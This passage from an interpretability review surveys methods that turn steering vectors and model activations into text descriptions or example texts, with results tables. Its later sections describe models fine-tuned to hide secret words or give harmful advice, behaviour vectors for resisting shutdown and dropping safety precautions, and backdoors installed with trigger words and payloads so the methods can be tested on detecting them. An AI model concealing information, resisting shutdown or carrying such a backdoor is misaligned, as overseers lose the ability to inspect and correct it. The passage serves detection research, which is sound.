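Steering vectors usually combine several features, so it matters how a reader trained on single features responds to a sum. Meng and colleagues added two directions at half strength each. The reader described the sum of an exhaustion feature and a deadlines feature as "deadlines and exhaustion". It described river names plus overflowing as "river overflow", and enthusiasm plus coffee as "love of coffee". In these cases the reader related the two concepts, which a list of features would not do.

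These are selected examples, and others lost information. Combining a feature for "firmware updates and security" with one for version numbers gave "software version numbers", which leaves out security. The answers are also only a few words long, like the training labels. That is too short to describe a steering vector made of a dozen features, so a short description gives little information about what else the vector contains.

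The reader's answers to reversed directions are harder to judge because there are no labels to check them against. When Meng and colleagues reversed the feature for "lessons learned" and a second feature for lessons, the reader described both as "lesson plan", although the two directions are almost perpendicular. It described two reversed features for recent events as "dates and years". They take this as a sign that the reader has learned how meaning varies with the sign of a direction. It could also be an artefact, since SAE features never have negative activations and the reader was therefore not trained on reversed directions. Steering the subject model with a reversed lesson direction would show whether it promotes lesson plans.

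Meng and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the scores vary across random seeds. Their reference labels are also not ground truth. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the reader's answer, "forever", seems more precise.

### Rewarding descriptions that make the feature fire

A reader trained only on existing labels cannot learn that a label was wrong. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second stage of training that uses the subject model's activations to determine which descriptions are better.

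The reader is the instruction-tuned version of the subject model. He and colleagues add the feature's direction at a placeholder after the second layer, scaled to the length of the vector already there. They first fine-tune the reader on Neuronpedia's labels, using 10,000 features for Gemma-2-9B. They then take 5,000 further features and build a preference pair for each:

1. The reader writes six candidate descriptions of the feature.
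2. Another language model writes four texts from each candidate.
3. The subject model processes the texts, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of them.
4. The candidate with the highest score becomes the preferred description.
5. The rejected description is the best of those that score at least 15 per cent lower.

Suppose the six candidates score 20, 18, 16, 9, 2 and 0. The preferred description is the one that scores 20. The candidate that scores 18 is only 10 per cent lower, so the one that scores 16 becomes the rejected description. The reader learns more from this near miss than from a description that is obviously wrong. Features are left out if no candidate scores well or if all score about the same.

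Direct preference optimisation then trains the reader on these pairs. With y₊ for the preferred description and y₋ for the rejected one, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] )

Here π is the probability that the reader being trained gives to a description, π₀ is that probability before this round, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred description gains probability relative to the rejected one, and β controls how far the reader may move from its starting point. The improved reader then writes new candidates, and the procedure runs once more.

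One Llama-3.1-8B feature shows the effect. After imitation alone, the reader described it as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and no text written from that description activated the feature strongly. After the first round, the description mentioned shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and eight of ten texts activated the feature strongly. After the second round, it specified the building and commissioning of Royal Navy ships, and all ten texts did.

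To test the readers, He and colleagues had a model write ten texts from each description and counted those that reached half of the feature's highest recorded activation. This is stricter than the hit rate used by Pepper and colleagues, for which any activation is enough. They tested 300 unseen features per layer and compared the reader with Neuronpedia's default labels and with labels written by two much stronger models:

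| Subject model and layer | Default labels | GPT-5 labels | Claude Sonnet 4.5 labels | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 27.8% | 49.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 54.5% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9% | 46.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 35.3% | 44.4% | 53.6% |
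| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 18.6% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

The reader scores highest in every row, but this test closely resembles its reward. In both, a model writes texts from the description, and the score depends on the feature's activation on those texts. He et al. changed the prompts between training and testing, which rules out only the crudest form of overfitting. The reward doesn't penalise a description for leaving out most of what a feature responds to, and, unlike detection, none of their automatic scores involves testing descriptions against existing text.

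The test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in which a judge matches a description to steered output, is better evidence because the reader received no training on it. The reader led on five of the six layers. At layer 15 of Llama it scored 76 per cent against 70 per cent for the GPT-5 labels, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference was 0 to 12 points, so the lead there could be close to zero. There was also a trade-off when He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per feature from two to ten: descriptions became better at making features fire and worse at predicting the effect of steering. They suspect that choosing among more candidates by activation alone favours narrower descriptions.

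The training reduces how often features share one vague label. He and colleagues took pairs of Llama features from the tenth with the least similar directions, and counted how often the two descriptions were among the most similar tenth. This happened for 15.9 per cent of the pairs with the default labels, 6.7 per cent with Claude's and 3.7 per cent with the trained reader's.

Their results also bear on the claim that a reader can outperform its training labels by averaging out their errors. One test measured the share of descriptions that separate activating texts from neutral ones. On Llama's layer 15, the first round of preference training raised this share by 20.3 percentage points, and the second round brought it to 68 per cent. The reader trained by imitation alone must therefore have scored below 48 per cent, while the labels it imitated scored 49 per cent. Averaging gave no visible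 advantage on this test when the reader had one description per feature and no feedback from activations.

### Whether a model is its own best reader

All these readers are the subject model or a close relative of it, usually because the vectors then have the right length. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of reader matters. They trained several models to describe Llama Scope features of Llama-3.1-8B, inserting each direction at the embedding layer and fine-tuning the reader on Neuronpedia labels. Readers whose vectors had a different length also learned a linear projection from the subject model's space into their own.

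A judge rated how similar each description was to the existing label. Li and colleagues also scored descriptions by simulation. They defined a direction's activity as its dot product with the residual stream, so the test works for directions that have no encoder. They could therefore score descriptions of the difference between two activations, such as those for a sentence about Paris and the same sentence about Rome. These differences resemble steering vectors, although a steering vector averages over many pairs.

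| Reader | Similarity to labels | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection trained beforehand | 74.1 | 45.2 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection started at random | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 12.3 |
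| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B untrained, best of five strengths | 40.1 | 36.4 | 21.0 |

All scores are out of 100. Copying the label of the nearest training feature scores 58.5 for similarity, so a good part of any similarity score reflects features that resemble ones the reader saw in training. The trained Llama reader scored clearly higher than this baseline. On simulation, it also scored slightly higher than the existing labels, which got 43.3.

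Li and colleagues conclude that models explain their own features better than other models do, and they attribute this to the models' privileged access to their own internals. The figures support a weaker claim, that a good reader needs an activation space that lines up with the subject model's. Using the same model is the easiest way to get one, but other models can also work. Both the earlier Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned version do about as well on SAE features as the subject model itself. The 70B model catches up almost completely once its projection has been trained to match the two models' activations on ordinary text. Li and colleagues also report that a reader performs better the more similar its activations are to the subject's.

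The translated features of Gemma 3 1B fit this reading, since a 27B reader described them no worse than the 1B model did.

Alignment matters most when labels are scarce. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8 per cent of the full training set, the Llama reader reached 71 per cent of its final similarity score. Qwen reached only 35 per cent of its final score, which was lower than Llama's. Alignment also matters more for directions unlike those in the training set. Qwen scored only a few points below Llama in simulation on SAE features, but on activation differences it fell to 12.3, while the untrained Llama model scored 21.0. A reader from another family can therefore score well on the dictionary it was trained on but fail on activation differences, the vectors that most resemble steering vectors.

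## Giving a direction to a reader trained on whole activations

Activations are much easier to get than well-labelled directions, because any text yields thousands of them and the text indicates what they contain. Some researchers therefore train readers on activations from ordinary text and only afterwards give them directions. The two main designs are question-answering readers, which receive an activation and a question about it, and natural language autoencoders, which write a free-form description from which a second model has to rebuild the activation. Neither is normally trained on bare directions, so how well a reader describes a steering vector depends on how well it generalizes to them.

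### Readers that answer questions

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. The main obstacle was the lack of training data that paired activations with correct descriptions. Pan and colleagues created this data by writing the answers into the subject model's instructions. For example, they might instruct the subject model to talk like a pirate, record activations from the conversation that follows, and pair them with the question "What is the assistant's tone?" The reader receives the question and some of the activations, but not the text of the conversation. On tasks such as uncovering a hidden instruction, it did better than probes, which are small classifiers usually trained for one property at a time.

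In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers on a much broader mixture of about a million examples. Only 64,000 came from the *LatentQA* data. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets, about topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. In the remaining 600,000, the reader received one or more consecutive activations and had to predict the words just before or just after them. This last task needs no labels, so the number of examples is limited only by the available text.

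A prompt to an activation oracle might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first three question marks are placeholders for activations. The reader adds each activation to its own residual stream after the second layer, using norm-matched addition with α = 1. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the vector at each placeholder, but the vectors there became up to 100,000 times longer during training. Norm-matched addition gives every input the same strength, which removes the difference between strong and weak vectors.

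Karvonen and colleagues compared readers trained on the first dataset, the first two, and all three, across twelve combinations of model and test. Readers trained on all three did best in ten combinations and were within the margin of error of the best in the other two. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the researchers cut the full mixture for Qwen3-8B to 400,000 examples, the same number as in the first two datasets together. The reader trained on this reduced mixture still beat the one trained on the first two datasets on most tests, and training on the full million examples improved results further.

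One of their tests checks whether the reader can report something that is not in the text. They fine-tuned subject models on invented biographies of 100 people, gave each model only "My name is" and one of the names, and asked the reader for facts such as the person's favourite food. The readers for three open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent without training, and the reader for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. These scores are low, but the fine-tuned models may not have represented the facts well. They answered more than 80 per cent of direct questions correctly, but only about 55 per cent of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, where guessing would get about 50 per cent right.

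Karvonen and colleagues also tried adding SAE features to the training data. They kept about 45,000 Qwen3-8B features whose automatic labels scored above 80 per cent on detection, and made four yes-or-no questions from each label. In a separate task, the reader wrote out the five texts that activated a feature most. The reader became much better at describing features, though its descriptions were no better than the labels GPT-5 mini had written from top-activating texts. On the tests with fine-tuned models, the extra data made little difference or slightly worsened results. They left this data out of the final mixture, so the standard activation oracles were not trained on bare directions.

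### Better training data and a wider set of tests

Users of activation oracles complained that the answers were often vague or invented. A follow-up project in 2026 revised the method and released a collection of tests called AObench. Its main change was to replace the *LatentQA* questions with questions about the subject model's written reasoning. The researchers split this reasoning in two, gave the reader activations from the first part, and asked about the second. Another model chose questions that the text of the first part would not answer, so the reader had more reason to use the activations. The researchers also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers at once, used more text written by the subject model, and doubled the injection strength.

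AObench includes tests of whether the reader can tell what a text is about, predict the result of a sum, or explain why the subject model is about to backtrack in its reasoning. Replacing the questions improved results across these tests. The new readers were noticeably less vague but only slightly more capable overall. Doubling the injection strength raised the score on a test for invented details from 79 to 85 per cent, where higher is better.

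Some of the earlier readers' failures came from the scoring. When asked whether a reply was sycophantic, the original Qwen reader nearly always answered "no", so its accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing. But when a sycophantic reply and an ordinary one were picked at random, it gave "yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic one 83 per cent of the time. For yes-or-no questions, the relative probabilities of the two answers can therefore be more informative than the answer itself.

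The original reader was better at explaining why the model was about to backtrack when it had more activations to read. Its explanations scored 1.26 out of 5 when it was given only the activation at the last token, and 2.10 when it was given the last 50 activations. The second score was also higher than that of Qwen3-8B, which was asked the same question with the full text in view. A steering vector or SAE feature is a single vector, so it doesn't provide the additional activations that improved these explanations.

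### Natural language autoencoders

The autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues need neither questions nor labels in their main stage of training. Their loss is

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is an activation scaled to length 1, z is the reader's description of it, and R(z) is the vector that a second model, the reconstructor, computes from z alone. The reader and the reconstructor both start as copies of the subject model. In the reader's input, the activation replaces the embedding of a placeholder word. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, and a trained affine map turns its vector at the last token into R(z).

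An untrained copy writes nonsense when it is given an activation from the middle of the network in place of a word embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The reader learned to produce this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is about 0.3 to 0.4. The lists are Claude's guesses about what a model might represent. The reader still writes in their style at the end of training, in short paragraphs that often open with the genre and format of the text.

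The next stage uses reinforcement learning, because gradients cannot pass through the reader's choice of words. In the version for open models, the reader writes several descriptions of the same activation, and a description gets a higher reward the closer its reconstruction is to h. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8) in the two-entry model, and three descriptions lead to the reconstructions (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their squared errors are 0.08, 0.40 and 0.80, which average about 0.43. The update makes the first description more likely and the third less likely, and hardly changes the probability of the second. On the same batch, the reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step, which brings its output for each description closer to h.

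This stage raises FVE to its final range of 0.6 to 0.8, but slowly, because FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

### Why the text need not be readable or true

The loss compares two vectors and depends on the description only through the reconstructor, which is learning at the same time, so any consistent code the two models share would work as well as English. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text degenerated into garble while the FVE went up. In practice, the supervised start and a penalty for drifting too far from the reader's initial word probabilities prevent this. The reader could also copy out the source text for the reconstructor to process again. The descriptions sometimes quote it, but they are under 500 tokens long, and many training activations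 come from longer passages.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so a code based on word choice or word order is unlikely. These tests would not detect a consistent error, such as "Portugal" for Peru, because it would survive translation.

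The loss does not reward truth either, so the autoencoder that started with false descriptions could reach almost the same FVE as the one that started with ordinary ones. In the autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, false details remained about as common throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative on tests with known answers. Some of those gains were small. On one classification test, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent during reinforcement learning, so it already had most of its ability after the initial supervised training.

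The two designs can be combined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned autoencoder readers on the *LatentQA* data to answer questions. These readers did better than a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with no earlier training on activations, but a copy first trained to reproduce the words before an activation was often just as good and took less computation. Longer reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the result.

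They still see an advantage in descriptions produced without a question. Asking whether the model has inferred that the user is a Russian speaker suggests an answer, and the reader can say yes without using the activation. Rewording a question also changed the scores of their question-answering readers by up to ten percentage points.

### Making a steering vector by editing a description

Since the reconstructor turns text into vectors, it can also be used for steering. The user edits a description z to get z′ and computes

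Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

The user then adds Δ to the subject model's activation h at a chosen strength α:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Working with the difference helps because R(z) is an imperfect copy of h. Content the two descriptions share, including false details, should largely cancel.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to change the rhyme in the "grab it" couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse", and it worked about half the time. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", but some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with R(z′), scaled to the right length, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme. Some of the failures on Opus may therefore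 come from editing at the wrong layer.

The word "mouse" appears in the edited description, so Δ might simply make the model more likely to say "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula and averaged the resulting vectors. Adding the average at that one token increased odd answers more effectively than adding a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the vector apparently changed how the model interpreted the formula. However, the behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

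Making a vector this way does not require a set of contrasting prompts, and the two descriptions show exactly what its maker meant to change. The vector may also change other things, because the reconstructor may associate them with the edited words.

### What a direction lacks

Users can give a direction to either kind of reader by putting it where an activation would go. As with SAE encoders, the problem is that a steering vector lacks the default component of ordinary activations. In the two-entry model, for example, the activations (5, 3) and (5, 0) scale to about (0.86, 0.51) and (1, 0) at length 1, and a reader learns to interpret modest differences between such vectors. Their unscaled difference is (0, 3), which scales to (0, 1), unlike any activation in the training data. Questions about "this text" may not fit either, because they assume there is a text.

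Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied this with the public autoencoders for four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They began with word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the description contained "queen". Across some 30,000 such combinations, 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions named the right word, depending on the model, and almost none named the subtracted word. The rate was still 77 to 82 per cent in cases where the added word's activation never suggested the answer by itself, as "Baghdad" might suggest "Iraq".

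The descriptions therefore follow addition and subtraction rather well, but these combinations are an easier input than a steering vector. Adding two activations and subtracting one leaves one copy of the default component, so the result still resembles an ordinary activation. In the two-entry model, the result's first entry would still be about 5.

### Describing what fine-tuning changed

A harder test uses the difference between two models. The researcher runs the same prompt through a fine-tuned model and the original, and subtracts one activation from the other at the same layer and token:

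v = h_fine-tuned − h_original

Most of the default component should cancel. The reader is also being applied to a model it was not trained on. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that this was seldom a problem after light fine-tuning, except in Llama-3.3-70B, where the FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the fine-tuning. The original autoencoder was useless for Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than five trillion further tokens.

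They then used sets of 20 models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They prompted the models with neutral requests, such as one for a poem about rain. For most of the models, the secret word appeared in at least some descriptions of the difference vector. Descriptions worked best at the tokens before the user's message, such as those of the system prompt. Activations at these tokens don't depend on what the user writes, so each fine-tuned model has one fixed difference vector per position, much like a steering vector for the effect of its fine-tuning.

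The most informative position varied from model to model, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend looking at several. They also recommend comparing the descriptions with those for other fine-tuned models. The words "book" and "song" often came up even for models whose secret was something else, so their appearance is only weak evidence about a model's secret.

Further training on difference vectors can help. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning with six of the secret-word models and a set of analogies, and added a bonus whenever a description contained the right word. On seven secret words that the reader had not trained on, the share of descriptions naming the word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. The Qwen reader rarely named the secret words of other models, so it had not just learned to mention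 more nouns. The bonus rewarded only the secret word, and the reader's descriptions shifted from the model's behaviour to that word, with fewer words to do with hints and concealment than before.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested changes that one word can't sum up. They gave activation oracles the differences for six models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, and always asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An agent built on GPT-5 read ten answers and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about, and another model graded the guess from 1 to 5. The average grade was 2, which means the agent found the topic but did not notice that the advice was bad. The Activation Difference Lens, which applies Patchscopes and steering to the same difference vectors, also averaged 2, but it needs tuning for each task. Half of the fine-tuning data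 was ordinary chat, and only one of the six models misbehaved outside its topic, so higher grades may not have been possible.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues repeated the comparison on three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and included an autoencoder. The last column is for an agent that could put up to five prompts to the two models but saw nothing of their internals:

| Fine-tuned on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Agent without internals |
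|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods beat the agent without internals. The order among them is uncertain because only three models were tested, and the activation oracle came first on finance but last of the three methods on medicine. The autoencoder's low grades are partly due to the style of its descriptions, which tended to open with a genre label such as "Blog-style article tone" and mention financial advice in passing. The label appeared in nearly every description and the advice in only some, so the agent took the label for the main finding. This style comes from the summaries that Claude wrote for the autoencoder's initial supervised training.

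### One reader for several subject models

Training a separate reader for every subject model takes a lot of compute, especially when the models are large. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a way to share one reader among several subject models. A small network, the adapter, turns an activation from the subject model into several vectors that the reader takes in as if they were words. The first stage of training changes only the adapter, so that the reader can reproduce the text that led up to the activation. The second stage trains the adapter together with a LoRA on the reader, using about 950,000 questions and answers. Adding another subject model then requires training only a new adapter while the reader stays unchanged, although each layer also needs its own adapter.

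A reader built on Qwen3-4B interpreted activations from Llama-3.1-8B almost as well as a reader built on Llama itself. The Qwen reader scored 0.369 on BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer is in meaning to the reference answer, and the Llama reader scored 0.379. When the Qwen reader had learned to answer questions from its own activations and only the adapter was new, it scored 0.346. An activation oracle built on Llama scored 0.362, and untrained methods scored below zero. Part of the readers' performance comes from the questions rather than the activations. With the adapter's output removed, the fine-tuned reader still did fairly well on classification, but it did much worse at recalling facts from the text or summarising it.

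These tests used activations from passages of at most 64 tokens and did not include bare directions. Directions are harder to handle with the adapter than with the affine map that Meng and colleagues used between Gemma models, because the adapter contains attention layers, which make the effect of adding a direction v depend on the activation it is added to. A user could put v through the adapter by itself, although the adapter was never trained on such inputs, or add v to a real activation and compare the reader's answers with and without it. The first option looks risky, because the Qwen reader that Li and colleagues trained did badly on activation differences from Llama.

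## Generating text that activates a direction

A reader can also write example texts that activate a direction, leaving others to work out what the examples have in common. The usual labelling pipeline takes its examples from a corpus, which may contain little text that activates a particular direction strongly. A reader that writes its own examples doesn't have this limit. These examples are also easier to check than a description, because anyone can run them through the subject model and see whether they activate the direction.

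### Activation inversion

This approach began with activations. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, define the information in an activation z by the set of texts that produce nearly the same activation:

B = { x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

Here f(x) is the activation that the text x produces, D is a measure of distance, and ε is a threshold the researcher chooses. If every text in the set has John as its subject and the texts otherwise vary freely, the activation encodes little besides the fact that the subject is John.

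Nobody can search all possible texts, so Huang and colleagues train a language model, the decoder, to reproduce a text from its activation. They then sample from the decoder with added noise, run each sample through the original model and check whether its activation falls within the threshold. This check guarantees that the accepted texts belong to the set, but they may not be representative of it. For example, if the decoder never generated texts about Mary, the name John would look more important than it is.

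In one case study, a small model counted how many times a letter occurred in a string. At one point in the model, the accepted strings all contained "g" three times. A layer later, at the colon before the answer, the accepted strings still had a count of three but the letter varied, so the model had passed on the count and mostly dropped the letter.

*InversionView* used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) extended the method to models with up to 7 billion. *InverseScope* adds noise to the activations during training to keep the decoder from learning to copy one source text, and feeds the activation into the decoder through separate layers. On a task about completing sentences with the right name, these changes cut the share of samples outside the threshold from 10.2 to 3.5 per cent. However, each decoder writes only the kind of input used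 in its task, such as sentences from a fixed template, so it could not produce examples of an arbitrary concept.

### Rewarding text for activating the direction

A decoder trained to recover source texts is a poor fit for a steering vector, which has no source text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues therefore train a reader to write any text that activates the direction it receives. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. It starts as a copy of the subject model, Qwen3.6-27B, and its score for a text x and a direction v is

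s(v, x) = max_t cos(v, h_t(x))

Here h_t(x) is the subject model's activation at token t, at layer 42 without any injection. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) in the two-entry model, and a three-token text produces the activations (5, 0), (5, 3) and (4, −3). Their cosine similarities with v are 0.60, 0.93 and 0, so the score is 0.93.

Training starts with eight million pairs of a direction and a text. Half of the directions are activations from web pages, each paired with the 8 to 64 tokens that led up to it. The other half are encoder and decoder directions from an SAE with two million features, paired with the passages that activate those features most. The MAEM receives each direction the way an activation oracle does and learns to write the paired text, so nobody has to write labels.

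Training then switches from imitation to reinforcement learning. The MAEM writes eight texts for each direction, the subject model processes them, and the update makes texts with above-average scores more likely. The reward scores only the last 16 tokens of each text and includes a small penalty for length. Again, half of the directions are activations and half come from the SAE.

The subject model stays frozen, so the MAEM cannot develop a private code with it, as the two halves of a natural language autoencoder could. The MAEM could still learn to write degenerate text that scores well, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues have not tested how much more training would degrade the text. So far the output is readable, and a judge rated it at least as coherent as the passages the activations came from in 67 per cent of comparisons.

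Checking an example takes one pass through the subject model, with no reader, judge or injection involved. On 486 activations from unseen documents, one generated text scored 0.76 on average, and the best of eight scored 0.82. The best passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens scored 0.57. (These scores subtract the mean activation first, so the default component does not inflate them.)

A high score shows that the text activates the direction, but not that everything in the text is part of the direction's meaning. For one activation, taken from an article comparing the milk of different mothers, the best example scored 0.88 but was about the bacteria in different mothers' guts. The best example can also be in a different language from the original text. For activations from Greek text, a language classifier recognised only 36 per cent of the best examples as Greek, though it may have made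 some errors on such short texts. Like detection, this check tests only what activates the direction, not how the direction affects the model's output.

### Comparing readers on steering vectors

De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared four methods on steering vectors that the MAEM had not seen in training. They computed each of 334 concept vectors as a difference of means between 48 texts that show a concept and 48 that do not. They trained another 119 vectors by preference optimisation for behaviours such as narcissism and resisting shutdown.

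The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read eight texts from one method and chose among ten candidates. For behaviours, the candidates were five traits and their opposites, so getting the sign wrong counted as an error. For the J-lens, the judge read a short summary of the ten top tokens instead of eight texts.

| Method | Concept vectors | Behaviour vectors |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
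| J-lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Corpus search | 61.4% | 51.3% |

The differences between the MAEM and the autoencoder could be due to chance, but both clearly beat the other two methods. The MAEM's texts average 49 tokens, while the autoencoder's descriptions average 194. The judge could identify 93.7 per cent of the concepts from just one MAEM text each.

The first column leaves out concepts from code and mathematics, which were harder for every method. On 128 code concepts, the MAEM reached 69.5 per cent and the autoencoder 67.2 per cent. On 38 mathematical concepts, they reached 42.1 and 50.0 per cent. The test itself caused part of the difficulty, since the judge identified only half of the mathematical concepts from genuine examples.

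The list of candidates also helps the judge more than it may seem to. One MAEM text for the vector about removing safety precautions to be more helpful had Nikola Tesla regretting that the laws of nature limit the efficiency of machines and so "the good that could be done". The judge identified this vector every time, but someone without the list would have to work out that the common theme was impatience with restrictions, rather than Tesla or machines.

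Examples are especially easy to misread when the concept is about a text's form. For a vector built from structured lists, all 64 of the MAEM's texts were lists, but the items were political, and the judge chose an answer based on their content. A description could have said that the texts were lists.

Content filters can also block examples of harmful behaviour. De Schamphelaere and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but its filter blocked 66 per cent of the sets of MAEM texts for concept vectors and 29 per cent of the autoencoder's sets.

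### Concepts the subject model has not stated

The next tests used activations, so they concern the model's state at one token rather than the meaning of a direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues took three sets of prompts from Gurnee and colleagues. The first has 102 short passages, each about an unnamed concept. The second has 92 questions that require an unnamed intermediate step. In the third, the model writes a neutral sentence after an instruction that mentions one of 21 topics or asks it to focus on that topic. A method succeeded if any of its eight texts contained the concept as a whole word or, for the J-lens, if the concept was among the top ten tokens.

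| Method | Passages | Questions | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 28.4% | 50.0% | 40.5% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 48.0% | 81.5% | 38.1% |
| J-lens at the same layer | 10.8% | 20.7% | 4.8% |
| Corpus search | 8.8% | 31.5% | 2.4% |

The autoencoder leads on the first two sets, only partly because its descriptions are longer. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues cut the descriptions to 64 tokens, the autoencoder still named 45.1 and 67.4 per cent of the concepts. They also had a model judge whether the texts named the concept, correcting for the model's tendency to answer yes. By this measure, the autoencoder's lead on passages fell within the margin of error, but its lead on questions remained. The J-lens improved with eight layers, reaching 41.3 per cent on questions.

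The MAEM does well when retelling a scene states what the original left unsaid. For a passage about a ration book in a drawer and letters that stopped after a telegram, it wrote about a man who did not come back from the war. Given a question, it tends to write a similar question with the missing step filled in. When a prompt asked for the capital of the largest island nation, the MAEM named Indonesia in seven of eight texts, while the autoencoder named Australia or New Zealand. The autoencoder did better on a prompt about the ocean off the country best known for Carnival. It named Brazil every time, while the MAEM wrote about Jamaica in seven of eight texts.

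The score could not show which reader was right about the island nation. In the MAEM's texts, cosine similarity peaked at the final "at" and was close to zero at "Indonesia". The autoencoder's texts scored about as well where they quoted "capital at", even though they named the wrong countries.

On the third set, the MAEM named the topic in 57.1 per cent of cases when the instruction only mentioned it, but in 23.8 per cent when the instruction told the model to focus on it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that the MAEM may pick up what the prompt makes prominent rather than what the model is deliberately thinking about.

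### Directions from a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, the payload, that a particular trigger sets off. De Schamphelaere and colleagues installed 48 backdoors in the subject model, each with a LoRA consisting of one read direction, which detects the trigger, and one write direction, which produces the payload. In 32 of them, an ordinary word triggered three words on an unrelated theme. For example, the model wrote "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". The other 16 had a three-digit code as the trigger. The figures below are the share of 16 texts per direction that named the target, averaged over directions. For word triggers, the corpus search covered only the first 16 backdoors.

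| Target | Direction | MAEM | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload of a word trigger | Write | 85% | 2% |
| Trigger word | Read | 69% | 49% |
| Payload of a code trigger | Write | 21% | 2% |
| Trigger code | Read | 0% | 5% |

For 30 of the 32 word triggers, at least one text from the write direction named the payload. The texts almost never matched the payload of a different backdoor, so the MAEM was not just writing about common themes.

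These figures are upper bounds. Reversing both directions of such a LoRA leaves its behaviour unchanged, so the correct sign is unknown. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried both signs and kept the one that named the target more often, which requires knowing the target. When they counted the texts from both signs, the share that named the trigger word fell from 69 to 35 per cent.

The check on the subject model also fails here. On average, the best of the MAEM's 16 texts for a write direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.066, about the same as the best corpus passages for random directions. Corpus passages for the write directions scored slightly higher, at 0.088, although they hardly ever mentioned the payload. For one backdoor with a payload about glaciers and tundra, the MAEM wrote a fluent text about soil acidity. A low score would not have revealed this mistake, because the correct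 texts for other backdoors scored low too. The MAEM can evidently identify the content of some directions that its texts do not activate, but those texts then need to be checked against outside evidence, just as a description would.

### Better activation, narrower labels

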